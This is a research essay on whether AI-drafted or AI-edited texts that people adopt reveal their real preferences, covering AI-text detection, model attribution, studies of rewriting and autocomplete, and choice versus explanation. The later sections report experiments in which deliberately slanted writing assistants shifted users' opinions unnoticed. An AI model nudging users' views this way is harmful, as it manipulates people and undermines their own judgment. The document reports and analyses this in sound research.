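AI text is now common on the web but unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 AI had written or edited text on 32.8% of English-only pages, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. A solver that learned preferences from adopted web text would learn disproportionately from English-language businesses.

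Visokay and colleagues had to correct their detectors' raw results. They estimated how often the detectors wrongly flag human text using pages from before 2022, since hardly any of those could contain AI text, and how much AI text the detectors miss using labelled examples. One detector caught only about 15% of the AI text among the non-English examples in a multilingual test set, so they ran it only on English pages. Corrections like these give a good estimate for the web as a whole but don't show which pages the detector got wrong.

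Detection of AI writing in individual texts has recently become much better. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave leading models a single document and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. Across 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written ones and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. On news articles published after the model's release, it flagged 0.5% of those that a specialised detector considered human. Even if it wrongly flagged 0.5% of human pages, about 98% of the pages it flagged would contain AI text, assuming that 24% of all pages did and that the model caught 97% of those.

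The main weakness in detecting AI wording is text that people wrote and AI edited. In one test set, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. In a smaller sample of 860 documents, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised AI wording in 81% of texts that combined human ideas with AI prose, compared with 96.5% of texts made entirely by AI.

Desai and colleagues also asked the models whether a person or an AI had come up with a text's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 was right about 97% of the time. This could help a solver considerably. If a resident planned a letter to the council and had a machine write it up, the argument is the resident's own, and they accepted only the wording from the machine. If the machine also supplied the argument, the resident may have adopted that too. Neither judgment shows whether anyone compared the text with an alternative, or even read it before publishing.

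### Can it tell which model made the proposal?

The next step is to identify the system that made the proposal, so that the solver can learn its habits. Leading models can often name the company whose model wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 did so correctly for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no model got more than 35% right for the other eight developers in the test. One reason may be that some developers train their models on a competitor's outputs. The three strongest models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, citing features of Claude's style such as its dry wit.

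Naming the exact model is much harder. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result, 10.7%, but it identified the right model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. The exact version usually matters, because one version might draw arches half the time and the next 62.5% of the time. A solver that confused the two could mistake a product update for a change in people's taste.

A later solver may do better with today's texts. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the source of 64% of the texts from the test's three models released before mid-2025, probably because its training data included far more of their writing, or discussion of it. A system trained in a few years could identify the models of 2026 equally well, but it would have the same difficulty with models released just before its own training ended.

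Specialised tools have a similar problem with new model versions. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model separately to the writing of five model families, such as GPT and Claude. Their method identifies the source of a new text by comparing how probable the text is under each adapted model, and it limits how much any single word can count. It named the right family 99.7% of the time when the subject areas and model versions were familiar. Accuracy was 98.0% for new subject areas, 84.3% for new versions and 74.3% when both were new. Random guessing would give 20%. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) also notes that methods for identifying a model don't always carry over from one language to another.

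A solver that knows the exact model version still needs the prompt. If a resident asks for a stone arch, all four designs will probably be stone arches, so the resident's preference for arches over beams is in the request rather than the choice. A solver that asked the same model for a bridge could run it a thousand times and still get the wrong proposal distribution. JourneyDB keeps its prompts, but businesses that publish AI-written pages rarely include the prompts they used.

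The company that runs the original system could avoid most of this guesswork. If it logs the prompt, all four designs and the one the user kept, it can see which type users chose when both were offered. Another developer that finds the winning design on the council's website has to infer the prompt and the rejected designs from that design alone.

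## What do adopted texts show about a person, compared with their own writing?

Suppose a solver can tell that a machine drafted a resident's letter to the council, which machine it was, and that the resident read the draft before sending it. The letter may still reveal either less or more about the resident than one they would have written alone. Researchers have begun to test this by collecting both kinds of text from the same people, or by comparing people's own texts with AI rewrites. They mostly measure how well readers or programs can judge a writer's opinions, personality or background, so the results are only indirect evidence of what the writer wants.

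### Writers who chose the machine's paragraph

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues studied 2,939 people who wrote about politics with and without AI, and 11,091 readers who judged the writers from their texts. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each responded to three political propositions, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers then gave the rating, the reasons or the paragraph to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which wrote its own paragraph. Writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They then said which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

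Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They probably didn't prefer the AI paragraphs to save effort, since they had already written their own.

Readers who did not know that AI was involved rated each paragraph and its writer on 29 measures. Even with the writers' edits, the AI paragraphs gave a different impression from the writers' own on every measure. Röttger and colleagues left out cases in which writers preferred their own version, so people would plausibly have used the AI texts that remained. On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the AI paragraphs 23 points more informative, and their writers 10 points more optimistic, 8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. The odds that readers placed a writer in a higher education bracket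 were about five times as high for the AI paragraphs.

The writers also became harder to tell apart, with ratings varying less on 22 of the 29 measures. People whose own paragraphs ranked at the 10th percentile for apparent confidence gained 18 points from AI, while those at the 90th percentile gained fewer than 3. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because a paragraph that happened to get harsh readers would probably do better with new ones. But the standard deviation of all confidence ratings also fell, from 24.1 to 20.5.

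The model changed the impression more when it had less to work from. Averaged over the 20 measures with a 0-to-100 scale, the shift was 10.5 points when the model was given only the writer's rating and 4.8 points when it rewrote the writer's full paragraph. Yet even when the model had only the rating and had to supply every argument, writers preferred its paragraph to their own more than half the time. A solver that read such a paragraph would learn which arguments the writer was willing to put forward, but these might not be the ones that had persuaded the writer.

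### Which paragraph was the better guide?

Of the writers who preferred the AI paragraph, 52% (about a third of all cases) said it reflected their opinion better than their own writing did. If they were right, the text they adopted shows what they thought more accurately than the text they wrote.

This is some evidence against the view that human writing already gives a solver most of what it needs. It is what the opposing view predicts, since people who can't put an opinion into words may still recognise it when a machine does. It also makes "distortion" harder to interpret, because the study uses the word for a difference between the impressions that two paragraphs gave, which doesn't show which impression was correct. Suppose a writer rated their agreement at 90, and readers put it at 70 from the writer's own paragraph and at 88 from the machine's. The machine's paragraph would make the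 writer seem more extreme, but it would also give the more accurate impression.

The writers' explanation isn't conclusive either. They picked it from a list of possible reasons just after reading a fluent argument, which may have changed their view or made a vague one firmer. An AI paragraph could also reflect someone's opinion more accurately than their own writing does, while revealing less about their education or income.

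Writers disliked some of these effects when the researchers asked about them directly. On a scale of acceptability from 0 to 100, they gave 81 to AI making their writing clearer, but only 35 to AI making their politics seem more extreme. They may not have known that AI does this, so Röttger and colleagues repeated the procedure with 669 new writers and warned some of them that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. These writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing and again before choosing. The warning had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI paragraph or preferred it.

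A further experiment with 769 writers suggests a reason. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. The researchers then had the model write several versions and automatically selected the one whose stance seemed closest to the writer's. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, but writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph in 49% of cases, down from 59%. The milder versions also seemed less clear and less confident, and writers had wanted clarity and confidence.

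A solver with only the adopted paragraphs could therefore conclude that people like to sound more extreme than they are, which is the opposite of what the writers said. The writers were choosing between whole paragraphs, and the clearer ones were also more extreme, so their choices couldn't show whether they wanted clarity or extremity. Similarly, Larian and colleagues' robot learned little about lava from random paths.

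These were also low-stakes choices by paid volunteers. People who had to defend a paragraph in front of colleagues might edit it more.

### What AI rewriting removes

Röttger and colleagues' readers formed impressions that nobody checked against the facts. By contrast, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, collected writing by people who had also answered questionnaires about their personality, values or background. They trained classifiers to predict these traits from the original texts, then ran the same classifiers on versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini.

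The people who wrote the texts never saw the rewritten versions, so the experiment measures how AI rewriting changes a text, not what people adopt. Some might have rejected a version that misrepresented them, although the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study seldom edited when they could.

The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how often a classifier's labels are right with how many of the real cases it finds. The last column is calculated from the others and shows the share of the classifier's advantage over random guessing that disappeared after rewriting.

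| Trait | Original text | After AI rewriting | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

Rewriting removed between a third and a half of the classifiers' advantage over guessing for most traits, and nearly all of it for age. The drops look small because the classifiers were not much better than guessing to begin with.

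The new errors were also biased. The classifiers more often labeled writers of the rewritten texts as older, male and Democratic, and as having stronger moral concerns but less empathy. Such errors are worse for a solver than random ones, which tend to cancel out over many texts. If rewriting makes every letter sound a little older, an estimate of a town's average age from a thousand letters will be precise but too high.

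Some of the loss may come from the method, because the classifiers were trained on original texts. Classifiers trained on rewritten texts might find clues that these missed. Sourati and colleagues therefore also checked, without a classifier, whether particular kinds of words were linked to particular traits. In the original texts, men used fewer negative emotion words than women. After rewriting, this gap was almost two thirds smaller and no longer statistically significant. But people who cared strongly about purity still used more religious words, with the same correlation as before (0.21).

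Some of the links that Sourati and colleagues count as lost hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to stop being statistically significant. Rewriting weakened some clues a great deal and barely affected others, so how much a solver loses depends on what it is inferring.

A rewritten text can also lose its author's style but keep what the author had to say. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested whether a program that recognises writing style could still name a text's author after AI had rewritten it to be clear and professional. Its accuracy fell from 81.5% to 15% with posts by 50 bloggers, and from 71% to 19% with emails by 20 employees of the energy company Enron. It stayed at about 70% with news articles, because each journalist covered a fixed subject and the subject was enough to identify them. A resident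 who always writes about fishing would probably be recognisable in the same way.

The main tests used a small model, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash removed nearly as much from the blogs and about as much from the emails. Most of the loss remained even when the prompt asked the model to keep the writer's voice.

In a test with 20 bloggers, the program identified all of them once it had eight original posts from each, but with AI-rewritten posts, adding more stopped helping once it had identified about half. To infer one person's preferences, a solver has to work out which texts came from that person. Midjourney's public records give each user a number, but letters on a council's website may have no such label. If AI has rewritten the letters, a solver may not be able to tell that the same resident sent five of them.

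### Texts that people edited or helped to write

Nobody in those two studies had a say in the rewritten text, but the 81 participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) could edit the AI drafts. They picked kinds of writing in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some pieces alone. For others, they listed the details to include, got a draft from one of OpenAI's models and spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

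The researchers measured style with a program like Malik and Awan's. Editing moved people's drafts more towards their own style than towards other participants' styles, so people were adding something individual and not just making the text sound human. But the edited texts remained closer to AI writing than to the person's own. They also resembled other people's edited texts more than they resembled anything the same person had written alone.

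The participants, however, rated their edited texts as just as true to their style as the ones they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future when style mattered. The program may have detected features that people don't care about. It may also have underestimated the resemblance between each person's edited and unaided texts, because they were for different tasks, and people write an apology differently from a wedding speech.

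The edits revealed more than most choices from a menu do, because each one shows what the machine proposed, that the person rejected it and what they wanted instead. One person changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another replaced a flowery phrase about a generous spirit with "an amazing man". Someone else added words from a traditional Church of England eulogy. A solver that sees only the finished eulogy, however, can't tell which words the person changed, and the machine wrote most of the text.

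Autocomplete gives people more control, because they can accept or ignore a few words at a time. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks off. Some got GPT-4o suggestions as they typed, and the others wrote without them. The suggestions supplied about 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'.

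A classifier trained on the unaided texts distinguished the two nationalities with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 83.5% for one trained on the AI-assisted texts. Each classifier was tested on the same kind of text it was trained on, which avoids the mismatch in Sourati and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy fell much more for the emails, from 82.9% to 60%. An email to a boss doesn't mention a favourite dish or festival that would reveal the writer's nationality. The 60% is only slightly better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails.

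The suggestions had less effect on which favourites people named. When people began to write about food, GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first, and for festivals it always suggested Christmas. Most of the Indian participants who had these suggestions named something else. Three of the 36 with suggestions chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 who wrote without them. That is weak evidence of influence, because if sushi were equally popular in both groups, all three people who chose it would be in the larger group by chance about a fifth of the time. The share who chose Christmas barely differed (13.9% with suggestions and 12.5% without).

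The reasons and details changed more than the favourites did. One participant who wrote alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, also mentioned lamps but ended with family gatherings, gifts and a time of happiness and warmth, which could equally describe Christmas. A solver could infer from either essay that the writer loves Diwali, but could infer much more from the first about what the writer loves about it.

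A log of the suggestions that people turned down would help only a little. Participants rejected almost 88% of the suggestions they saw, but they dismissed more than two thirds of those within half a second, often by continuing to type. Many of these rejections probably happened because the person was in the middle of a sentence, not because they disliked the suggestion.

### Four emails against 500 choices

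The studies so far are about what a finished text reveals. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, compared writing and choosing as ways of teaching a model what one person wants. One of the researchers wrote four emails as examples of their own style, and also picked the better email in each of 500 pairs written by Mistral 7B, a fairly small language model.

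DITTO, the method for learning from the emails, turns a person's writing into choices between texts. It first trains the model briefly on the person's emails. The model then writes its own answers to the same requests, and DITTO assumes that the person would prefer their own email to every one of them. It trains the model on these preferences, has it write new answers, and repeats the process. It also assumes that later versions of the model are better than earlier ones. Four emails can therefore supply as many comparisons as the training needs without anyone having to compare texts.

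The researchers trained a model directly on the real choices, using a standard method for learning from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Even with all 500 choices, the model came no closer to matching the one trained on four emails. Shaikh and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's emails all being unlike the person's own. Picking the less stiff of two stiff emails shows that the person prefers less stiff writing, but not what their own email would sound like.

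In a second version of the test, Mistral learned from the four emails before it generated the pairs. The options were then closer to what the person wanted, and choices between them did improve the model. But matching DITTO still took more than 500 choices.

The test was preliminary and involved only one model and one person, who was also one of the researchers. It also measured style, which writing is particularly good at revealing, since most of the information in a page concerns language.

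The result seems to contradict Stiennon and colleagues' summarising experiments, in which adding people's choices worked better than learning from human summaries alone. But those researchers wanted to meet a standard that many people shared, had a large collection of choices, and used a model that could already write some good summaries for people to pick. Choices are much less useful when the aim is to match one person and no proposal comes close.

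Shaikh and colleagues also tested DITTO with 16 volunteers, who each supplied four emails. They could start from a GPT-4 draft, and those who did often changed nearly half of it. The volunteers then compared new emails without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO's emails won 69% of their comparisons, while GPT-4's won 47% when it followed instructions the volunteers had written and refined themselves. The volunteers could recognise and produce emails they liked, but had more trouble describing what they wanted. So heavily edited AI drafts can be good evidence of what a person wants, at least when the person edits them to show it.

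### Facebook Likes and posts

Researchers compared choices with writing on a larger scale before AI writing tools were common. Facebook users can "Like" the page of a band, a shop or a joke, and they also post updates in their own words. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) had both kinds of data for each of 2,623 Americans, along with their self-reported incomes.

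Likes added very little to predictions of people's incomes once their posts were available. Predictions from Likes had a correlation of 0.27 with real incomes, compared with 0.41 for posts and 0.43 for both together. Squaring these correlations shows that Likes account for about 7% of the differences in income, posts for 17%, and both together for 18%.

The average person had 822 Likes and had written 18,377 words, or about 22 words per Like. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, which used an older set of Facebook data, reported an average of 20 words per post. The comparison was therefore between similar amounts of data, with roughly one Like for each post.

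Likes may reveal more than posts about personality, the opposite of the pattern for income. In *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, Bailey, Matz and colleagues (2020) used existing predictions of people's scores on a personality questionnaire. Predictions from Likes had an average correlation of 0.56 with the real scores, compared with 0.41 for predictions from posts. But the Likes came from 9,237 users and the posts from 3,215, and the two groups had different entry requirements and statistical methods. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the comparison by Matz and colleagues is fairer, although it covers only income.

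A Facebook Like resembles an adopted output in that people can choose something they couldn't have made, as when someone who can't rap Likes Eminem. But Likes are easier to interpret. They stay separate from the user's own words, whereas an adopted letter mixes the user's words with the machine's. People also find pages to Like all over Facebook, rather than choosing from four proposals by one machine. And the researchers had hundreds of Likes from a known person, while a later solver may have only a single anonymous letter.

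Income and personality aren't preferences, either, so a Like for Eminem may be poor evidence of someone's salary and still be excellent evidence that they enjoy Eminem.

### What each kind of evidence shows best

A person's own writing is better evidence of what they would bring up without prompting and of how they differ from other people. The resident who fishes from the bridge will mention a bench in their own letter, but a machine that has only been told they support the bridge probably won't. If the resident tells the machine about the bench, it will probably stay in the finished letter, since rewriting changes style more than subject matter. An adopted letter can be better evidence when a resident has a definite view but can't express it, because it shows what they were willing to sign, including arguments they could not have written themselves.

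Adopted letters are least reliable as evidence of how strongly people feel. In Röttger and colleagues' study, AI made writers seem more confident, especially those who had seemed least sure. A council that received 100 such letters might find hardly any lukewarm ones and conclude that the town cared deeply about the bridge. The residents' own letters could mislead the council in the opposite direction, because a clumsy writer can sound less certain than they are. The council would be better informed if it also saw the AI drafts with each resident's changes marked.

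## Does accepting an output show a preference at all?

Even a draft with every change marked wouldn't show why a resident left the other sentences alone. The resident may have agreed with those sentences, or disagreed too mildly to rewrite them. They may have wanted something the machine never offered, or been persuaded by the text while reading it. Some people publish AI text without reading it. A later solver that treats every adopted output as a preference will be wrong about what many of these people prefer.

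### Saving effort

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Whenever a participant paused, an AI assistant suggested how to continue. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to argue for one side. Right after each session, they replayed it and asked the participant what he or she had been thinking at each point.

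Participants accepted suggestions mainly because they agreed with the content, admired the prose, found it easier to judge a sentence than to compose one, or treated the suggestion as a default they could change later. Agreement was the most common reason, but it was often weak. One participant kept suggestions because nothing in them contradicted what the participant had intended to say. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".

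Under the choice rule, a wish to save effort can look like a preference for the output. Suppose residents like a machine's letter as much as the one they would write themselves, but value a free evening at 1.1 units of reward. With β at 1, they will accept the machine's letter at odds of 3 to 1. Residents who enjoy writing but prefer the machine's arguments by 1.1 will accept it equally often. A solver given only the acceptance rate can't distinguish the two groups. Röttger and colleagues observed that people rarely made edits, but for the same reason this is weak evidence that people agreed with every sentence.

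People are less likely to accept an output just to save effort when they choose from a menu. Accepting any of the four bridge designs takes the same effort, so effort can't explain why residents chose the covered bridge over the steel beam, unless one design was preselected. Autocomplete usually offers a single suggestion, and the only alternative is to write something yourself, which takes more effort.

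People do check suggestions before accepting them. Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment with a similar assistant. Participants who had the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than those who wrote alone. The researchers estimate that participants with the assistant spent at least 37 seconds of a roughly 250-second session evaluating suggestions. But for much of that time, they may have been checking only that they didn't object to a sentence, which is a lower standard than checking that it was the one they wanted.

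### Asking students for reasons

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested whether people accept fewer bad suggestions when they have to explain their decisions. Students on a data science course at a US university each wrote a short proposal for analysing data. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to suggest eight changes to each proposal, four sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misused theory with fictitious references. The others recommended irrelevant data, misinterpreted possible results, or proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

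The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 64 to do the same but also write a brief reason for each decision. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the first two and show how far each decision should move an observer's odds.

| | No reasons required | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
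| An acceptance favours "sound" by | 1.2 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| A rejection favours "flawed" by | 1.8 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |

When students didn't have to give reasons, their acceptances were very weak evidence of whether a suggestion was good. Their rejections were more informative, but a later solver usually sees only what people kept. Requiring reasons made both acceptances and rejections more informative, without making students less likely to accept good suggestions.

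Presumably no student wanted fictitious references, so these acceptances reflect poor judgment or inattention rather than preference. Tao and colleagues can't say whether writing reasons made students think harder, just slowed them down, or led them to suspect that something was wrong with the suggestions. The exercise was ungraded, so students had little to lose by accepting a bad change. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than current models usually produce, so the acceptance rates don't apply to ordinary use.

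Students often gave weak reasons for their choices. They justified accepting flawed suggestions with remarks like "worth adding", and many who rejected the suggestion with the dubious theory missed what was wrong with it. Eighteen of them objected only that the theory contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, while just 14 students questioned whether it was true. A solver that saw those 18 rejections might infer, correctly for some of the students, that they dislike counterarguments.

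### Preferences that the menu can't show

Someone choosing between an apple and a banana can't show that they want a mamey, a tropical fruit. This example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much of what people want is missing from the options that AI models produce.

The researchers showed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India responses to everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing. For most requests, they had prepared responses that differed along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to self-expression. On the first dimension, for example, a chatbot could comfort a grieving person by appealing to their faith or by reminding them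 that healing takes time.

People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. Some of the variation among people is probably chance, because each person's score on a dimension came from only about seven choices, but chance can't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

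When a model generated four responses independently, the set included a traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and one that favoured survival values 30% of the time. Someone who wanted a traditional response would usually have had to pick the secular one they disliked least.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn such a preference anyway. They used GPT-4o to simulate people who always chose the response closest to one kind of value, and trained Llama models on the choices. One training method used only the chosen responses, much as a later solver would. When the responses on each menu were sampled independently, even from 21 different models, the retrained models expressed the target value little more than before, because the menus gave the simulated people hardly any way to show their preference.

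To remedy this, the researchers asked a single model to write four responses that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of menus with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. Models retrained on choices from these menus beat the originals at expressing the target value about 70% to 90% of the time. The original models could already express traditional values but rarely did so by default. Users can also widen a menu by changing their request.

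In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those people express in it. A dataset can measure a preference for a feature only if the options differ in it. The researchers trained a program to find recurring differences between paired responses, used a language model to describe each difference, and then checked which differences predicted people's choices.

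They applied this method to seven datasets. In two of them, PRISM and Community Alignment, people received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came independently from many models and differed mostly in tone, style and whether the model answered at all. Zhang, Milli and colleagues built Community Alignment with their more varied menus, and its responses differed more in content. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. The choices could reveal this only because some pairs differed in how they treated sustainability.

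Even when the available outputs let people express a preference, that preference may hold only in one setting. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, while the people who chose responses for PRISM disliked both. A solver that knew what people had picked but not where could easily misjudge whether people like jokes.

### Suggestions that change opinions

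Some models of repeated training assume that people's tastes drift towards whatever a system produces. In experiments with writing assistants, people's opinions shifted in a similar way within a few minutes.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment whose logs Bhat and colleagues later reused. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, some had an assistant that favoured social media, and the rest had one that criticised it. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

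Participants then answered a survey without the assistant's help. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few noticed the assistant's slant. Even among participants who disagreed with it, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

Each assistant shifted the writers' posts by about half a standard deviation but their opinions, as measured by a survey, by only about a fifth. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but a solver that read the posts would probably overestimate how far the writers had changed their minds.

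The largest recent experiments extend this result to more serious topics. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues gave people biased autocomplete suggestions in two experiments with 2,582 participants. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026). Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* (2026) reports that the suggestions had more effect than giving people arguments to read, and that warning people about the bias didn't prevent the shift.

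Warnings may work better when people know that a machine is being used to persuade them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) describes an experiment on whether ChatGPT could change 2,144 Americans' views on economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive with people who had first read that its training data favoured the party they opposed. Autocomplete may avoid this resistance because people put its words into text they think of as their own.

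Suggestions can affect even the sentences that people write themselves. Bhat and colleagues divided the posts into 20 topics and found that the odds of a writer mentioning a topic were about four times as high if the writer had seen a suggestion about it. When they counted only words that the writer had typed, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Part of this link may run the other way, because the assistant continued whatever people had already begun to discuss. But some interviewees said that they had written about a topic only to argue with the assistant, so suggestions that people reject can also affect what they write.

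One reply is that an opinion changed by an assistant is still the person's opinion. If a resident now sincerely prefers arches, a solver that infers this from their letter is right, even though the machine's suggestions caused the preference. That is enough for a system serving the resident today, but a system that learned from many such letters could end up confirming views that an earlier model had suggested. The assistants in these experiments were also deliberately slanted, and ordinary ones probably have a weaker effect.

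### Publishing without reading

An output can also reach the public without anyone judging it. A travel company could generate pages about 10,000 bridges, publish them all unread and later delete those that earned too little from advertising. The surviving pages would reflect search rankings and advertising rates, whether or not anyone at the company liked the text. Commercial motives could help explain why Visokay and colleagues found AI text on a far larger share of .com sites than of .gov sites.

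Outputs that people accept without looking at them dilute the evidence from real choices, just as unlabelled human-made designs do. If a system draws arches and beams equally often, and people look at only a fifth of the designs they accept, a town where 75% of the real choices are arches will have arches in only 55% of its accepted designs.

Visitors' clicks are choices too, and they help determine which of the company's pages survive. But visitors usually click before reading the page, so their clicks are better evidence that they wanted to know about a bridge than that they liked what the machine wrote about it.

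Some people also accept suggestions without fully reading them. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees read suggestions in full for about four sentences, then trusted the assistant enough to accept them before reaching the end. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, 20 of the 65 students who didn't have to give reasons accepted all eight suggestions. Those 20 took a median of 53 seconds, or less than seven seconds per suggestion, while the others in their group took about two minutes. Having to decide on each suggestion separately didn't make students less likely to accept them all, since a similar share of a third group did so when they could accept everything with one click.

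Haste explains only part of the assistant's influence in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. Participants who finished in under 160 seconds moved furthest towards the assistant's view, but those who spent four to six minutes on their posts still moved about half as far. A company that logs how long its users take could give less weight to hasty acceptances.

### When choices predict better than explanations

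People are also unreliable when they explain what they want. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who regularly deal with email at work when they would like an AI to draft a reply. Each participant compared 15 pairs of imagined situations and picked the one in each pair where they would rather have help, for a total of 750 comparisons. The 16 situations differed in how urgent the email was, how much effort a reply would take, how important the sender was and whether the request was routine.

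Effort was the best predictor of people's choices, with a correlation of about 0.6 across the situations, while the correlation for urgency was roughly zero. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first on average. A solver that relied on their explanations would offer help with urgent emails, even though participants tended to choose help for difficult ones.

Lai and colleagues built one simple scoring rule with weights from people's choices and another with weights from their stated rankings. The first predicted 61.3% of the comparisons correctly, and the second predicted 57.7%. Giving all four factors equal weight did better than using the stated rankings, at 58.9%.

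This supports the idea that choices can reveal something that writing conceals, but the margin is small and the comparison was biased towards choices. The researchers tested the winning rule on the same 750 comparisons they had used to set its weights. The stated-preference rule gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort only 30%, although participants had ranked the two almost equally (2.06 and 2.18 on average, where 1 is most important). Participants were also choosing when they wanted help rather than which draft they liked.

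Participants also gave different reasons for their choices depending on when they explained them. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave straight after a choice, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that stressful deadlines are easier to remember, and that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work. A note written at the time may therefore be a better guide to why someone made a choice than a later account.

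The finding about effort also bears on why people accept suggestions. If people want help most when a reply is hard to write, accepting a draft shows a preference for avoiding the work, but not necessarily for the draft's content.

Other evidence suggests the content also matters. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more suggestions when the assistant shared their opinion, and about a quarter accepted none. But the researchers asked about people's original opinions only after the writing task, so the assistant may have influenced some of the answers. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 choices with the reasons people had written for them. About 60% of the reasons matched one of the main differences their program had found between the responses, compared with 33% for differences picked at random. Most people were apparently reacting to real differences in the text, though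 we can't be sure these decided their choices.

### Habit, influence and money in human writing

Residents who write without AI also pick up opinions about bridges from newspapers and neighbours, and a solver can't easily remove those influences from their letters. But different residents read different things, so some of these influences cancel out, whereas an assistant that everyone uses slants every letter in the same direction.

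Human writers also choose from a limited set of options, because they can only ask for what they have thought of. But these limits vary from person to person, so a resident who fishes might think of a bench while one with a pram thinks of a ramp. If a single model generates all the options, it leaves out the same things for everyone.

Money shapes human writing too. People wrote fake reviews and advertisements long before AI, and scientists leave out null results that journals are unlikely to publish. But somebody had to write each fake review, which limited their number. Publishing unread text in bulk is therefore a much bigger problem for adopted outputs than for a human-authored corpus.

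Writers also save effort by reusing old letters and stock phrases, but the effort they still make is evidence of how much they care. A resident who spends an evening writing to the council must care about the bridge enough to give up the evening. If a machine drafts the letter in a minute, the council can infer much less from receiving it.

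## Does the answer change for a system that has seen no human writing?

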